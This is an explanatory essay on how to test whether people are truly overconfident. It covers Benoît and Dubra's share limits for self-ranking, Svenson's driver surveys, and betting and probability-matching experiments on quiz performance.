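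Benoît and Dubra illustrate the problem with reaction times. Suppose a woman knows that reaction times in the population range evenly from 1 second to 0.1 seconds, in steps of a tenth of a second. Each step holds a tenth of the population, so a time of 0.3 seconds belongs in the 8th decile, counting up from the slowest. She doesn't know her own time, but she has this belief about it:

| Reaction time (seconds) | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
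|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decile | 4th | 5th | 6th | 7th | 8th | 9th |
| Her probability | 16% | 16% | 16% | 20% | 30% | 2% |

She can defend three answers if a researcher asks for her decile. Her most likely time, the mode of her belief, is 0.3 seconds, which puts her in the 8th decile. The median is 0.4 seconds, because she has a 52% chance of being at least that fast and only a 32% chance of being faster. That puts her in the 7th. Her mean time is 0.462 seconds, which rounds to 0.5 and puts her in the 6th.

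None of these is correct for every purpose. A person's median is the one needed to predict whether she would take an even-money bet that she is faster than a given share of people. Her mean is more useful for predicting whether she would take a bet that pays according to how much faster or slower she is than others.

Whether a person ranks himself in the top or bottom half of the population can depend on how he summarizes his beliefs about his ability. Benoît and colleagues imagine a man who has never taken an IQ test and knows that the median is 100. He thinks his IQ is 80 with probability 45%, 110 with probability 45% and 115 with probability 10%. He could honestly rank himself above the median because he has a 55% chance of being there, or below it because his mean IQ is 97.

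### At most twice the true share

Suppose that everyone reports the median of their belief. A driver who places herself in the top tenth then thinks she has at least a 50% chance of being there. In a large Bayesian population, the chances that people give themselves of being in the top tenth must average 10%. At most 20% of drivers can therefore place themselves in the top tenth, since 20% × 50% = 10% even if everyone else puts their own chance at zero.

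By the same arithmetic, at most 40% can place themselves in the top fifth and at most 60% in the top 30%. In general, if a share x of the population are each at least q sure of being in the top y, then

x × q ≤ y

If people report the median of their beliefs about their rank, anyone who places themselves in a top group thinks they have at least a one-half chance of belonging there. If those beliefs are rational, the share of people who place themselves in that group can be at most twice the group's actual share of the population. The same limit applies at the bottom, where at most 20% can place themselves in the lowest tenth.

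With ten bands there are eight conditions, one each for the top and bottom 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. The limit for the top or bottom half is 100%, which rules nothing out. Benoît and Dubra also prove the converse, that any set of answers meeting all the conditions could have come from some Bayesian population.

A small example reaches every limit at the top at once. An examiner knows how a hundred drivers rank and gives each one a lettered card. Drivers in the 10th and 5th deciles get an A, those in the 9th and 4th a B, those in the 8th and 3rd a C, those in the 7th and 2nd a D, and those in the 6th and 1st an E. The drivers know this scheme but have no other evidence of how they rank.

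A driver with an A has a 50% chance of being in the 10th decile and a 50% chance of being in the 5th. The 10th decile is therefore just barely a median of her belief, and she can report it. If all the drivers choose the higher of their two deciles, 20 of them report each decile from the 6th to the 10th. Then 20% place themselves in the top tenth, 40% in the top fifth, 60% in the top 30% and 80% in the top 40%. Half of the drivers are wrong by five deciles, though none has made a reasoning error.

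The median of these hundred answers is the 75th percentile, halfway through the 8th decile. The median self-placement in a Bayesian population can't be higher than that, because at most half of drivers can rationally think they are probably better than three-quarters of drivers.

The cards leave each driver exactly balanced between two deciles. The shares would have to be slightly smaller for every driver to think the higher decile more likely. Jin and Okui (2018), in *Testing for Overconfidence Statistically*, therefore state the published version of the theorem with every share strictly below its limit, which makes no practical difference. The cards are also strange evidence, because a driver in the 5th decile gets better news than one in the 9th. Bayesians could give answers within the limits, but such answers may be unlikely.

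The same limits apply to the average answer. The drivers' answers are spread evenly from the 50th to the 100th percentile and average 75, the highest average possible when rational people report their medians. The lowest possible average is 25. Kruger's mean percentiles were 26.5 for juggling and 24.8 for programming. The programming mean is below 25, but by too little to matter with 37 students. Bayesian students could therefore have given answers this low, but only if their evidence was about as extreme as the examiner's cards.

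### If people report something other than a median

The limit disappears if people work out their mean ability and then report where that ability would rank. Suppose a hundred car salespeople know that ten of them sell 100 cars a year each and that the other ninety sell between 0 and 20. Their manager gives the same encouraging comment to the ten stars and thirty of the others, and all forty know these proportions. Each of the forty should expect to sell at least 25 cars, because the stars' 1,000 sales alone average 25 across the group, and 25 is more than any of the ninety sell. All forty would therefore rank themselves in the top tenth by expected sales, although each has only a 25% chance of being there.

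Benoît and Dubra prove that any pattern of answers across the bands can arise in this way. Their proof depends on choosing a suitably lopsided distribution of ability. They concede that this would be a weakness if researchers had reason to think the trait was symmetrically distributed, but they know of no one who has defended their data on that ground. Symmetric distributions can also produce surprising results. In one of their constructions, 99% of people rationally believe that their expected skill is higher than the actual skill of 99% of people. This is possible because 98% of the population have identical skill, so a slightly higher estimate of their own skill puts someone above nearly everyone.

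Averaging possible ranks instead of possible abilities has the opposite effect. If the thirty ordinary salespeople in the favored group are spread evenly among the ninety, each of the forty has a 25% chance of ranking around the 95th percentile and a 75% chance of being ordinary, with an average rank around the 45th. Each person's average over these possible percentiles is 57.5, well below the top tenth. When everyone in a Bayesian population reports such an average, the answers must average 50, as with the easy and hard tests of g-ability. This condition is much stricter than the limit for medians.

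People who report their most likely decile are hardly constrained. To claim the top decile, they only need to think it slightly likelier than each of the other nine, and a chance of just over 10% can be enough. Almost the whole population could meet that condition.

### Svenson's drivers, row by row

Svenson (1981), in *Are we all less risky and more skillful than our fellow drivers?*, published the share of drivers who placed themselves in each band. These shares, added up from the top band, can be compared with the limits for people who report medians.

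| Drivers | Top 10% | Top 20% | Top 30% | Top 40% | Band of the middle answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit for a Bayesian population | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 71–80 (75th percentile) |
| American, safety (40 people) | 22.5% | 60.0% | 82.5% | 85.0% | 81–90 |
| American, skill (41 people) | 19.5% | 46.3% | 58.5% | 80.5% | 71–80 |
| Swedish, safety (35 people) | 5.7% | 22.9% | 51.4% | 65.7% | 71–80 |
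| Swedish, skill (45 people) | 2.2% | 15.6% | 40.0% | 51.1% | 61–70 |

No group comes near a limit at the bottom.

The Americans' safety ratings exceed all four limits at the top. Thirty-three of the 40 Americans placed themselves among the safest 30%, nine more than the maximum of 24 who could rationally have done so. Comparing the 33 with the 12 who really belong in that group would have given an excess of 21.

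The Americans' ratings of their own skill slightly exceed two limits. Nineteen of the 41 put themselves in the top fifth, where the limit is 16.4 people, and 33 put themselves in the top 40%, where it is 32.8. Two figures in the later literature don't match these ratings. Benoît and Dubra's 2007 paper puts the median American answer for skill in the 61–70 band, and Benoît and colleagues report that 82.5% of Americans placed themselves in the top 30% for skill, but that figure is for safety.

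Both Swedish groups stay within every limit. Only two of the 35 people who rated their safety, fewer than a tenth of them, placed themselves in the top tenth. The Swedes mostly avoided the highest band and clustered in the 71–80 band instead.

A small sample can violate a limit by chance. Jin and Okui therefore tested whether each group's answers could plausibly have come from a population that obeys all the limits. Checking several limits at once makes a chance violation more likely, so they drew 5,000 random samples from the actual answers to estimate how large the biggest violation would typically be. They ran three versions of the test.

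For American safety, the largest excess is 3.7 standard errors, at the top 30%, and anything over 2.9 would be significant at the 5% level. The three versions gave probabilities between 1.5% and 3% of an excess at least this large arising by chance. For American skill, the largest excess is only 0.8 standard errors, and the probabilities are 54% or more. For the Swedish groups, they are above 80%.

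These tests set aside limits that the data easily satisfy, which makes them better at detecting violations of the others. When Jin and Okui dropped that adjustment, two versions of the test still rejected the limits for the American safety rankings, but the p-value in the third rose to 6.4%. The evidence for true overconfidence about safety is therefore fairly strong for a sample of forty, but not overwhelming.

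This verdict assumes that the drivers reported medians. If they averaged their possible percentiles instead, their answers should average 50. Using the midpoint of each band, we get averages of about 77 for safety and 73 for skill among the Americans, and about 64 and 59 among the Swedes. Even the lowest is nearly three standard errors above 50. If the drivers reported where their mean skill would rank, no set of answers could show true overconfidence. The table therefore shows four cases of true overconfidence, one, or none, depending on how the drivers chose which band to tick.

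### A larger survey with the same bands

Svenson's groups were small, but Koppel and colleagues asked 413 Americans the safety question and 405 the skill question, using the same ten bands. For safety, 18.2% placed themselves in the top 10%, 46.5% in the top 20%, 70.7% in the top 30% and 86.0% in the top 40%. The last three shares exceed the limits, and the 70.7% does so by nearly five standard errors. For skill, the corresponding shares were 12.8%, 34.5%, 60.7% and 76.7%. Only the 60.7% exceeds its limit, by less than a third of a standard error.

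As in Svenson's American data, the safety answers are too high for Bayesians who report medians, but the skill answers are not. People may find it easier to be sure of how safely they drive than of how skillfully, or they may be more reluctant to admit to being dangerous. Koppel and colleagues paid people a nominal fee that did not depend on accuracy, so the answers could include some boasting. Answers above the limit for honest Bayesian medians could therefore come from people who misjudge themselves or from people who exaggerate.

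The comparison group also matters. Svenson's participants ranked themselves within the room, so exactly 30% of them belonged in the top 30%. The larger survey's participants, online workers with an average age of 40, ranked themselves among drivers in their state. If online workers are safer than other drivers, more than 30% of them belong in the state's safest 30%. By the same arithmetic as before, 70.7% could rationally place themselves in that group if at least 35.4% belonged there, so a modest difference between the sample and the state could explain the whole excess.

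### Scales from "much less" to "much more"

Many surveys ask people to compare themselves with the average person on a scale, without mentioning ranks. Benoît and Dubra describe a 1995 study in which Alicke and colleagues had students rate themselves on traits such as dependability. The scale ran from 0 (much less than the average college student) to 8 (much more), with 4 meaning about the same. Researchers usually infer overconfidence if the average rating is above the midpoint.

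A survey can appear to show overconfidence even if everyone knows their own ability exactly. In Benoît and Dubra's example, two drummers rate themselves against each other on a scale from −5 (much worse) to 5 (much better). They agree that only timekeeping matters, and that one keeps time with 80% accuracy and the other with 30%. The better drummer chooses 4 and the worse one chooses −2. The average is 1, which would count as overconfidence, but both drummers judge their abilities correctly. They differ only in what they think "much" means, and the scale doesn't require their ratings to sum to zero.

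The form of the scale can also change the answers. Benoît and Dubra cite a 1991 study by Schwarz and colleagues, who asked people how successful they had been in life. The ratings differed significantly depending on whether the scale ran from −5 to 5 or from 0 to 10.

Koppel and colleagues gave some of their participants a scale from 1 (far below average) to 7 (far above average). The ratings averaged 5.50 for safety and 5.28 for skill, and 81% of people rated their safety above the midpoint. The limits for ranks don't apply to these answers, because "far above average" doesn't correspond to any particular share of drivers. Only the share who rate themselves above average can be tested, and any share below 100% is rationalizable.

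A scale with objective units removes the vagueness about "much", but not the vagueness about "average". In 1980, Weinstein asked students how their chances of getting a good job offer before graduation compared with those of other students at their college. The choices ran from 100% less than average to five times the average. Suppose, as Benoît and Dubra do, that 80% of the students have a 30% chance of an offer and the other 20% are certain to get one. The median student has a 30% chance, but the mean chance is 44%:

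0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.44

A student with no information about herself should put her chance at 44%. If she takes "average" to mean the typical student's chance, she should answer that her own is nearly one and a half times the average. If every student knows equally little and reads the question the same way, the whole college could rationally claim to be above average. If they take "average" to mean the mean chance, they should all answer that they are exactly average.

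The usual reading is sound in that last case. Benoît and Dubra prove that if Bayesians compare themselves with the population mean and report the mean of their own belief, their answers should average to the population mean, because posteriors average back to the true distribution. In a large group, an average clearly above the population mean therefore shows true overconfidence, however lopsided the distribution is.

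Weinstein's students rated their chances above average, so they were truly overconfident if they reported their mean estimates. Benoît and Dubra think this is the most reasonable assumption when people are asked about a probability, but they suspect that many would compare themselves with the typical student. A researcher could avoid this problem by telling people the mean chance and asking for their own.

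Surveys can remove most of the ambiguity in self-reported ranks by asking each person for the rank they are as likely to be above as below. Otherwise, the researcher has to assume how people chose their ranks, and the conclusion may be wrong if that assumption is wrong.

| What the survey asked | How people answered | What a researcher can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Are you above or below the median? | With the median or mean of their belief | Nothing, for any share short of 100% |
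| Which tenth, or which percentile, are you in? | With the median of their belief | True overconfidence if more than twice the true share claim any top group, or if the middle answer is above the 75th percentile |
| Same | With the average of their possible percentiles | True overconfidence if the answers average clearly more than 50 |
| Same | With the rank of their mean ability | Nothing |
| Same | With their most likely tenth | Almost nothing |
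| How do you compare with the average, from "much less" to "much more"? | In any way | Nothing, because people can read the labels differently |
| Same, with objective units | With their mean, compared with the median person | Nothing from an average answer above the midpoint |
| Same, with objective units | With their mean, compared with the population mean | True overconfidence if the answers average clearly more than the population mean |

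## Testing stated probabilities against actual results

A bet shows what someone believes more clearly than a survey, where the researcher has to guess what a driver means by ticking a band. Suppose a student can choose between a bet that pays $10 if she finishes in the top half on a quiz and a random draw that pays $10 half the time. If she cares only about the money and chooses the quiz, she must think she has at least a 50% chance of finishing in the top half. Her score then shows whether she did. Benoît and colleagues ran two experiments of this kind and checked the results against three conditions that the beliefs of a Bayesian population must meet.

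### Three conditions and why they hold

Suppose a top group, such as the top 30%, makes up a share y of the population, and a share x of people think their probability of belonging to it is at least q.

| Condition | What it requires | What the researcher must collect |
|---|---|---|
| Share limit | qx is at most y | Who thinks their chance is at least q |
| Hit rate | At least a share q of those people really are in the top y | The same, and everyone's actual rank |
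| Average | The chances that people give themselves average y | The exact chance each person gives |

The share limit allowed at most 60% of Svenson's drivers to place themselves in the top 30%. The hit-rate condition requires at least half of the people who give themselves an even chance of being in the top 30% to actually be there. The average condition requires the chances people give themselves of being in the top 30% to average 30%, counting those who think they have no chance.

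All three follow from calibration. The chances must average y because a Bayesian population's beliefs average back to the truth.

Among people who state a probability of q or more of being in the top group, at least a share q belong there, because their beliefs are calibrated. This is the hit-rate condition. These people make up a share x of the population, so those of them who belong in the top group make up at least qx of the population. The whole top group makes up only y, so qx can't be more than y, which is the share limit.

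In an earlier version of their paper, Benoît and colleagues give the example of ten people about to take a math test. If seven of them thought they had at least an even chance of finishing in the top three, their chances would add up to at least 3.5, but there are only three places. Six people could think so without being mistaken. Suppose a short conversation reveals that six of the ten have advanced degrees in mathematics and the other four stopped at high school. The six can expect to take the first six places in an unknown order, so each has a 3 in 6 chance of a top-three place.

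### How the conditions compare

The share limit is the weakest of the three conditions, because any answers that meet either of the others also meet it. The proof above shows this for the hit rate, and the arithmetic that gave the limits for Svenson's drivers shows it for the average.

The hit-rate and average conditions do not imply each other. Suppose half of a class say they have a 90% chance of finishing in the top half and the other half say 10%, but the scores turn out to be unrelated to their answers. The stated chances average 50%, as they should, but half of each group finishes in the top half. These students are overprecise, meaning too sure of themselves in both directions, but the class as a whole has not placed itself too high.

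Suppose half of the class say they have a 100% chance of finishing in the top half, and all of them do. The others say 30%, and none of them do. Everyone who was more than 50% sure was right, so the hit rates are perfect. But the stated chances average 65%, which is higher than the 50% of students who finish in the top half. The average is too high because the weaker students gave themselves a 30% chance when they had none.

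The share limit is mainly useful when researchers can't collect all the data they want. It applies to old surveys such as Svenson's, which didn't measure the drivers' actual ranks. It also needs only one simple choice from each person. Asking for an exact probability takes a more complicated method, which people may not understand or have much reason to take seriously.

### Betting on a quiz or on poker chips

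For their first experiment, Benoît and colleagues recruited 134 people through the website of a research center at Carnegie Mellon University and analyzed the 129 who answered everything. To attract confident people, they advertised the study as "Test yourself" and said that pay would depend on performance and on bets about it.

Participants had ten minutes to answer the quiz's twenty math and logic puzzles and earned 25 cents for each correct answer. Benoît and colleagues made the quiz easy because people tend to rank themselves too high on easy tasks. One question asked what a leopard has in the way that a tiger has stripes. The median score was 18 out of 20.

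Before the quiz, everyone saw sample questions drawn from the same pool, and half also saw a chart of how earlier participants had scored. They then made three choices, each between a bet on their own score and a draw from a bag of ten poker chips. Each bet was worth $10. They made the same three choices again after the quiz, and the experimenters paid out on one of the six at random. The results below are for the choices people made before the quiz.

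| Bet on skill | Alternative | Chose the bet on skill | Share limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top half of earlier test-takers | 50% chance | 74% | None below 100% |
| Top 30% of earlier test-takers | 50% chance | 51.9% | 60% |
| Top half of earlier test-takers | 60% chance | 64.3% | 83.3% |

The 74% is the usual better-than-average effect, and any share below 100% is rationalizable in that case. The other two results are well below their limits of y/q, which are 0.3/0.5 = 60% and 0.5/0.6 ≈ 83%. 64.3% of a Bayesian population could prefer the bet on skill to a draw with any chance of winning up to 77.8%.

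A sample can fall below a limit by luck even if the population it comes from is above it, so Benoît and colleagues tested for this too. If more than 60% of the population thought they had an even chance of reaching the top 30%, a sample in which only 51.9% thought so would be unlikely, at the 3% level. For the 83.3% limit, the corresponding figure is below 1%. Luck is therefore a poor explanation of why these bets pass.

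### How sure people were

The bets also show how uncertain people are about their rank. People who knew they would finish in the top half would prefer the quiz to either bag of chips. But of the 74% who chose the quiz over a 50% chance, 22% switched to the chips when the chips offered 60%. These people, about one in six of all the participants, seem to have thought their chance of finishing in the top half was between 50% and 60%.

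Their doubts may have concerned luck on the day as well as their own ability, although the sample questions gave them a good idea of what to expect. Another 6% of participants did the reverse, choosing a 50% draw over the quiz but the quiz over a 60% draw. No belief about one's rank explains both choices, and Benoît and colleagues have no explanation for them.

The 74% thought they had at least a 50% chance of being in the top half, but many of them thought their chance was not much higher. The switching undermines the usual interpretation that these people were nearly certain they belonged there.

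### The appeal to intelligence

Benoît and colleagues also tried to make some participants want to think well of themselves, by telling them that they would take an intelligence test and that intelligent people tend to earn more, be healthier and live longer. The others read only that they would take a test of math and logic puzzles. If self-enhancement leads people to overrate themselves, the first message should have produced more bets on skill.

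It made no difference to the bets, but it lowered the average score from 18 correct answers to 16.6, which Benoît and colleagues interpret as choking under pressure. With only 129 participants split between the two messages, however, a difference of ten percentage points in the betting could easily have gone undetected.

Logg, Haran and Moore found in *Is overconfidence a motivated bias?* that motivation can inflate people's belief that they are better than average, but less so when the standard of assessment is clearer or the trait is defined more specifically. A score out of twenty is a very clear standard, so the result for the quiz bets is consistent with this finding.

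### A Bayesian population that would bet the same way

Each of the three betting results is rationalizable on its own, but the same people made all three choices. In the earlier 2009 version of the paper, Benoît and colleagues therefore constructed a single Bayesian population that would produce all three results. Each member receives one of four kinds of evidence about themselves.

| Evidence | Share of people | Chance of top half | Chance of top 30% | Bets they take on skill |
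|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very discouraging | 26% | Almost 0 | Almost 0 | None |
| Neutral | 10% | 50.1% | 10.8% | Top half against a 50% draw |
| Mildly encouraging | 13% | 60.01% | 26.3% | Top half against either draw |
| Encouraging | 51% | 72.9% | 50.001% | All three |

The rows add up to 74% for the top half against a 50% draw, 51% for the top 30%, and 64% for the top half against a 60% draw. The chances in the middle columns average 50% and 30%, as they must.

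The fit is exact only for the totals. In this population, nobody makes the inconsistent pair of choices, and fewer people switch than in the experiment. The fit also requires a quarter of people to be practically certain that they belong in the bottom half. The participants who turned down every bet on skill may have been that certain, or they may have thought their chances were 45%. Their choices are consistent with either.

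Benoît and colleagues concluded in 2009 that they could not reject the hypothesis that the participants were rational. They could not rule out overconfidence either, and gave an example of how a group's results can hide it. Suppose ten people take a Japanese vocabulary test, and only one of them knows any Japanese. That person will finish in the top half, which leaves four places for the other nine, so each of them has a 4/9 chance and should not bet on it. If the person who knows Japanese and two others bet on finishing in the top half, those two have made a mistake, but a researcher who saw that only 30% had bet on themselves might call the group underconfident.

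Checking the test results would not expose the mistake either. On average, the three people who bet would take 1 + 4/9 + 4/9, or about 1.9, of the places in the top half. That is a hit rate of 63%, above the required 50%.

### Comparing the bets with the scores

By the 2013 version of the paper, Benoît and colleagues had added a comparison between the bets and the scores and come to a different conclusion about the same 129 people.

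Sixty-seven people had bet on finishing in the top 30%. At least half of them should have done so, but only 22 (32.8%) did. The rate was only slightly lower among the 62 people who turned the bet down, 17 of whom (27%) finished in the top 30%.

These counts depend on how one treats ties, which were common because the quiz was so easy. The top 30% of 129 people is 39 people. Twenty-one had perfect scores and 33 had 19 out of 20, so only 18 of those 33 could be in the top 30%. Benoît and colleagues gave each of the 33 an equal share of the 18 places. Seventeen of the 33 had bet, and their shares added up to nine successes. The count also assumes that the participants were about as good as earlier test-takers, because Benoît and colleagues ranked them against each other, while the bets paid out on a comparison with the earlier group.

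A perfectly rational group could still produce this result through bad luck. To find out how likely that is, Benoît and colleagues considered the Bayesian population most likely to produce it. In that population, everyone who bets has exactly a 50% chance of reaching the top 30%, the lowest chance at which the bet makes sense. The probability of the result is then the probability of getting 22 or fewer heads in 67 tosses of a fair coin, which is less than 1%.

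The required hit rate is 60% for people who chose to bet on finishing in the top half rather than on a draw with a 60% chance of winning. Of the 83 people who made this choice, 54.9% finished in the top half. If each had a 60% chance of doing so, a result at least this low would occur one time in six, so the shortfall could easily be luck.

The data therefore passed both share-limit tests and one of the two hit-rate tests. A Bayesian population has to pass all four, apart from sampling error. Running four tests raises the probability that at least one fails by chance, but a result with a probability below 1% is still significant after allowing for that.

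The failed test doesn't show whether people placed themselves too high or read too much into how the sample questions went, as the students who said 90% and 10% did. If people's estimates of their own chances of reaching the top 30% averaged 30%, those who turned the bet down must have put theirs at about 8% at most, on average, because those who took it account for at least 26 of the 30 points. That seems low for an easy quiz, but the experiment did not record anyone's exact estimate.

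### Getting people to state their exact chance

The second experiment did record it, using a method called probability matching. A person states the chance that some event will happen, and a computer then picks a number at random. If the person's number is higher, she wins a prize if the event happens. If the computer's number is at least as high as hers, she enters a draw for the same prize, with the computer's number as her chance of winning.

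Suppose Carla thinks she has a 70% chance of finishing in the top half. The table shows her chance of winning for several of the computer's numbers, depending on the probability she states.

| Computer's number | If she says 50% | If she says 70% | If she says 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 70% (quiz) | 70% (quiz) | 70% (quiz) |
| 60 | 60% (draw) | 70% (quiz) | 70% (quiz) |
| 80 | 80% (draw) | 80% (draw) | 70% (quiz) |
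| 96 | 96% (draw) | 96% (draw) | 96% (draw) |

If Carla truthfully says 70%, she always gets the better of the two chances. If she says 50%, she gets a worse draw whenever the computer picks a number between 50 and 70. If she says 90%, she gives up a better draw whenever it picks a number between 70 and 90. Exaggerating can't improve her chance in the draw, because the computer's number sets it.

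*Explaining the BDM* presents the same procedure as a long list of choices. On each line, a person chooses between a bet on the event and a draw with a known chance of winning, and one randomly picked line determines the payment. Stating a probability of 70% means choosing the bet on every line where the draw's chance of winning is below 70%, and the draw on the other lines. The three choices in the first experiment were lines from lists like this one.

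Researchers also use scoring rules, which pay people according to how close their stated probability comes to what happens. *Explaining the BDM* objects that these rules depend on people being indifferent to risk. A cautious person may state a probability closer to 50% to avoid a very low payment. Probability matching has only one prize, so only the chance of winning it matters. *Belief elicitation in the presence of naïve respondents* says such methods are valuable for this reason, but also warns that researchers usually judge them by assuming that everyone responds in the best possible way.

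The method has no standard name, and sources differ on who invented it. Benoît, Dubra and Romagnoli (2020), in *Belief Elicitation When More Than Money Matters*, trace it to work by Smith in 1961 and an experiment by Ducharme and Donnell in 1973. Others credit Grether, who proposed it in 1981, and Karni, who analyzed it formally in 2009.

### What 74 students said and how they did

Benoît and colleagues used the method with 74 Carnegie Mellon undergraduates. The students had two and a half minutes for five practice questions. The experimenter then explained probability matching and why answering truthfully was in their interest. Each student chose a probability of finishing in the top half from a menu that ran from 0% to 100% in steps of two, starting at a point the computer set at random. Then they took a twenty-question quiz much like the earlier one. The prize was again $10.

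Before the quiz, students who had put their chance of finishing in the top half at 86% or more got a surprise choice. They could either lose $1 if they didn't finish in the top half or face a 20% chance of losing $1. Anyone who was really more than 80% sure should take the first option, and 13 of the 15 students did.

The 74 students gave themselves an average chance of 67.2% of being in the top half. Those chances add up to nearly 50 students, but the top half had room for only 37. A little of the excess arose because students could state only even percentages. A student who thinks her chance is 61% does best to say 62%, so a rational group could average almost 52%. The actual average is about six standard errors above that. Most of the excess came from students who had answered three or four of the five practice questions correctly.

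The students were still far from certain. The median answer was 70%, and only two students said 100%.

Because every student stated an exact chance, Benoît and colleagues could also test the share limit and the hit rate at many levels of confidence. The table shows results for some of these levels. The last column is the probability of a hit rate at least as low as the one observed in the most favorable Bayesian population.

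| Stated chance of top half | Students | Share of students | Share limit | Finished in top half | Probability by luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 60% | 53 | 71.6% | 83.3% | 60% | Over 50% |
| At least 66% | 45 | 60.8% | 75.8% | 60% | 24.2% |
| At least 70% | 41 | 55.4% | 71.4% | 59% | 7.9% |
| At least 74% | 31 | 41.9% | 67.6% | 58% | 3.9% |
| At least 80% | 26 | 35.1% | 62.5% | 58% | 0.8% |
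| At least 90% | 13 | 17.6% | 55.6% | 69% | 3.4% |

The students were within the share limit at all nineteen levels that Benoît and colleagues tested, usually by a wide margin. If an experimenter had asked them only whether they preferred the quiz to a draw with an 80% chance of winning, 35% would have said yes. That is well below the 62.5% limit, so the experimenter would have had no reason to suspect overconfidence.

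About 60% of the students who gave themselves at least a 60% chance of finishing in the top half did so, so as a group they were right. Students who said at least 80% did no better, though at least 80% of them should have finished in the top half if their stated chances were accurate. Above about 60%, a higher stated chance did little to predict a student's result, except perhaps among the few who said 90% or more.

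Of the sixteen hit-rate tests, six failed at the 5% level and eight at the 10% level. The tests overlap, since a student who said 80% also counts among those who said at least 74%, so the failures are not independent evidence. Four of the six failures at the 5% level are for thresholds between 74% and 80%, where the groups differ by only five students.

Another of the six, for the five students who stated a probability of at least 94%, is doubtful. Benoît and colleagues list four of them as finishing in the top half and give a probability of 3.2%, but that is the figure for three. For four, it would be about 27%. Their calculation may have rounded down a student who tied at the median score.

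Running many overlapping tests raises the same problem as checking several limits in Svenson's data. In a later version of their paper, Jin and Okui confirmed the results of these experiments with their method for testing several conditions together. The average condition avoids this problem because it involves only one test, and the students failed it by the widest margin.

### Did the method inflate the answers?

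Probability matching is harder to understand than a choice between two bets. A student might think that a higher number improves her odds in the draw, and report 80% when she believes 60%. If many students did this, the second experiment should show more overconfidence than the first, which used similar people and a similar quiz.

The probabilities students stated in the second experiment roughly match the bets in the first. In the second experiment, 90.5% of students gave themselves at least a 50% chance of finishing in the top half, compared with the 74% who bet on it in the first. But thirteen students said exactly 50%, which gave them no reason to prefer betting on the quiz to a draw with a 50% chance of winning. If none of the thirteen are counted as favouring the quiz, the share is 73%. If half are counted, it is 82%, and the difference from 74% is small enough to be chance.

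The same comparison at 60% gives 72% of students in the second experiment and 64% in the first. Excluding students who said exactly 60% lowers the 72% to 61%. Benoît and colleagues regard this as limited evidence that the more complicated method didn't inflate people's answers. It isn't evidence that either method avoids inflating them, because anything that makes people want to bet on themselves could affect both.

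### When the quiz isn't what people expected

The hit-rate condition assumes that people understand what the quiz measures. Benoît and colleagues imagine an "examination of logical reasoning" that people believe to be a perfect measure of logical ability. Suppose 40% have good reason to think they have at least an even chance of being in the top 30% on logic. This share is within the 60% limit. But the examiners designed and graded the test so badly that the scores are random. Only 30% of those people then finish in the top 30%, so they fail the hit-rate condition even though they judged their logical ability correctly.

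A milder version could happen in any experiment. For example, people might expect a test of inductive reasoning and get one of deductive reasoning, and so be wrong about the test rather than about themselves. In the first experiment, one mistake moved a person from a perfect score to a tie for the last places in the top 30%, so luck probably mattered more than people expected. This could account for part of the gap between the 32.8% who succeeded and the 50% who should have.

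Suppose people know that some quizzes measure ability well and others badly, and they allow for both when they state probabilities. Their hit rates would match those probabilities on average across all quizzes, but would be too low on a quiz that happens to measure ability badly. A researcher who ran only that quiz would be wrong to conclude that people are overconfident.

This problem doesn't affect the average condition. Half of the students finish in the top half however random the scores are, so rational students who know they are competing for 37 places should give themselves chances that average 50%. The average of 67.2% therefore can't come from a badly designed quiz alone, though it could come partly from students who misjudged how easy the quiz would be for everyone else.

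In the published abstract, Benoît and colleagues also limit the finding, stating that the data can't come from a rational population of people "who care only about money". A student who enjoys betting on herself, or wants to look clever to the experimenter, may state a higher chance than she believes, and with a $10 prize, doing so costs her very little.

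## Comparing the experiments that used an adequate test

Most experiments on overconfidence collect too little data to apply the average or hit-rate conditions. In a well-known experiment by Camerer and Lovallo (1999), people chose whether to enter a market in which the entrants who ranked higher on a test earned more. Cheung and Johnstone (2017), in *True Overconfidence, Revealed through Actions*, point out that whether a person expects to gain by entering depends on their beliefs about every possible rank, which a single yes-or-no choice can't reveal. Besides Benoît and colleagues, at least five research teams have collected enough data to test for true overconfidence, with conflicting results.

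### Probabilities for every tenth of the group

Merkle and Weber (2011), in *True Overconfidence*, asked German students for the probability that they were in each tenth of their peer group, rather than for a single mark on a form like Svenson's. The ten probabilities had to add up to 100%. A researcher can test these answers without knowing how people summarize their beliefs or what signals they have received. If the students are Bayesian, their beliefs average to the true distribution, so on average they must assign 10% to each tenth and 50% to the top half.

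In 2008, 64 business students at the University of Mannheim gave usable answers about five abilities and one health risk. They were not paid for accuracy. For some items the scale had quarters instead of tenths. For humor and programming, one group gave traditional single answers and another gave probabilities. For the other items, students gave both.

| Ability or risk | Single answers above the median | Average probability given to the top half |
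|---|---|---|
| Sense of humor | 96% | 80.6% |
| Getting along with other students | 84% | 80.6% |
| Performance as a student | 78% | 69.0% |
| Choosing investments | 54% | 50.0% |
| Programming | 32% | 36.2% |
| Risk of a heart attack before 40 | 25% | 31.0% |

For heart attacks, the top half means the half at greater risk, so the low figures show optimism. *Investor Beliefs and Actions* (Merkle 2011), the dissertation that reprints the study, gives identical averages for humor and getting along with others. Different numbers of students answered the two questions, so one of the averages may be a copying error.

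On humor, asking for probabilities gave clearer evidence of overconfidence than asking for a single answer. Of the 25 students who gave a single answer, 60% placed themselves in the top 30%, which is exactly the share limit. The 39 who gave probabilities put an average of 80.6% on being in the top half, far above the 50% that a Bayesian population would average.

For investing, the average was exactly right, but one of two statistical tests still rejected the hypothesis that the students had assigned an average of 25% to each quarter of the scale. They must have divided the probability unevenly within each half. Although noise can make best guesses bunch in the middle of a scale, it can't make a Bayesian population's average probabilities bunch there.

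Humor has no agreed measure, so the students may have judged themselves by different standards. Merkle and Weber therefore ran a second experiment in 2010, in which 50 students took tests of intelligence, memory, creativity and general knowledge before giving their probabilities. They paid the students by a scoring rule, which may have led cautious students to report more even probabilities than they believed. This would understate any overplacement. The students still thought they were most likely to rank between the sixth and ninth tenths, and Merkle and Weber again rejected the Bayesian explanation.

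### The most likely fifth

Burks, Carpenter and colleagues (2013), in *Overconfidence and Social Signalling*, gave trainee truck drivers two cognitive tests and asked them which fifth of the scores their own fell in. The researchers rewarded correct answers, so drivers did best by naming the fifth they thought most likely.

These answers, like those that name a most likely tenth, reveal almost nothing by themselves, but Burks and colleagues also had the drivers' scores, which make an adequate test possible.

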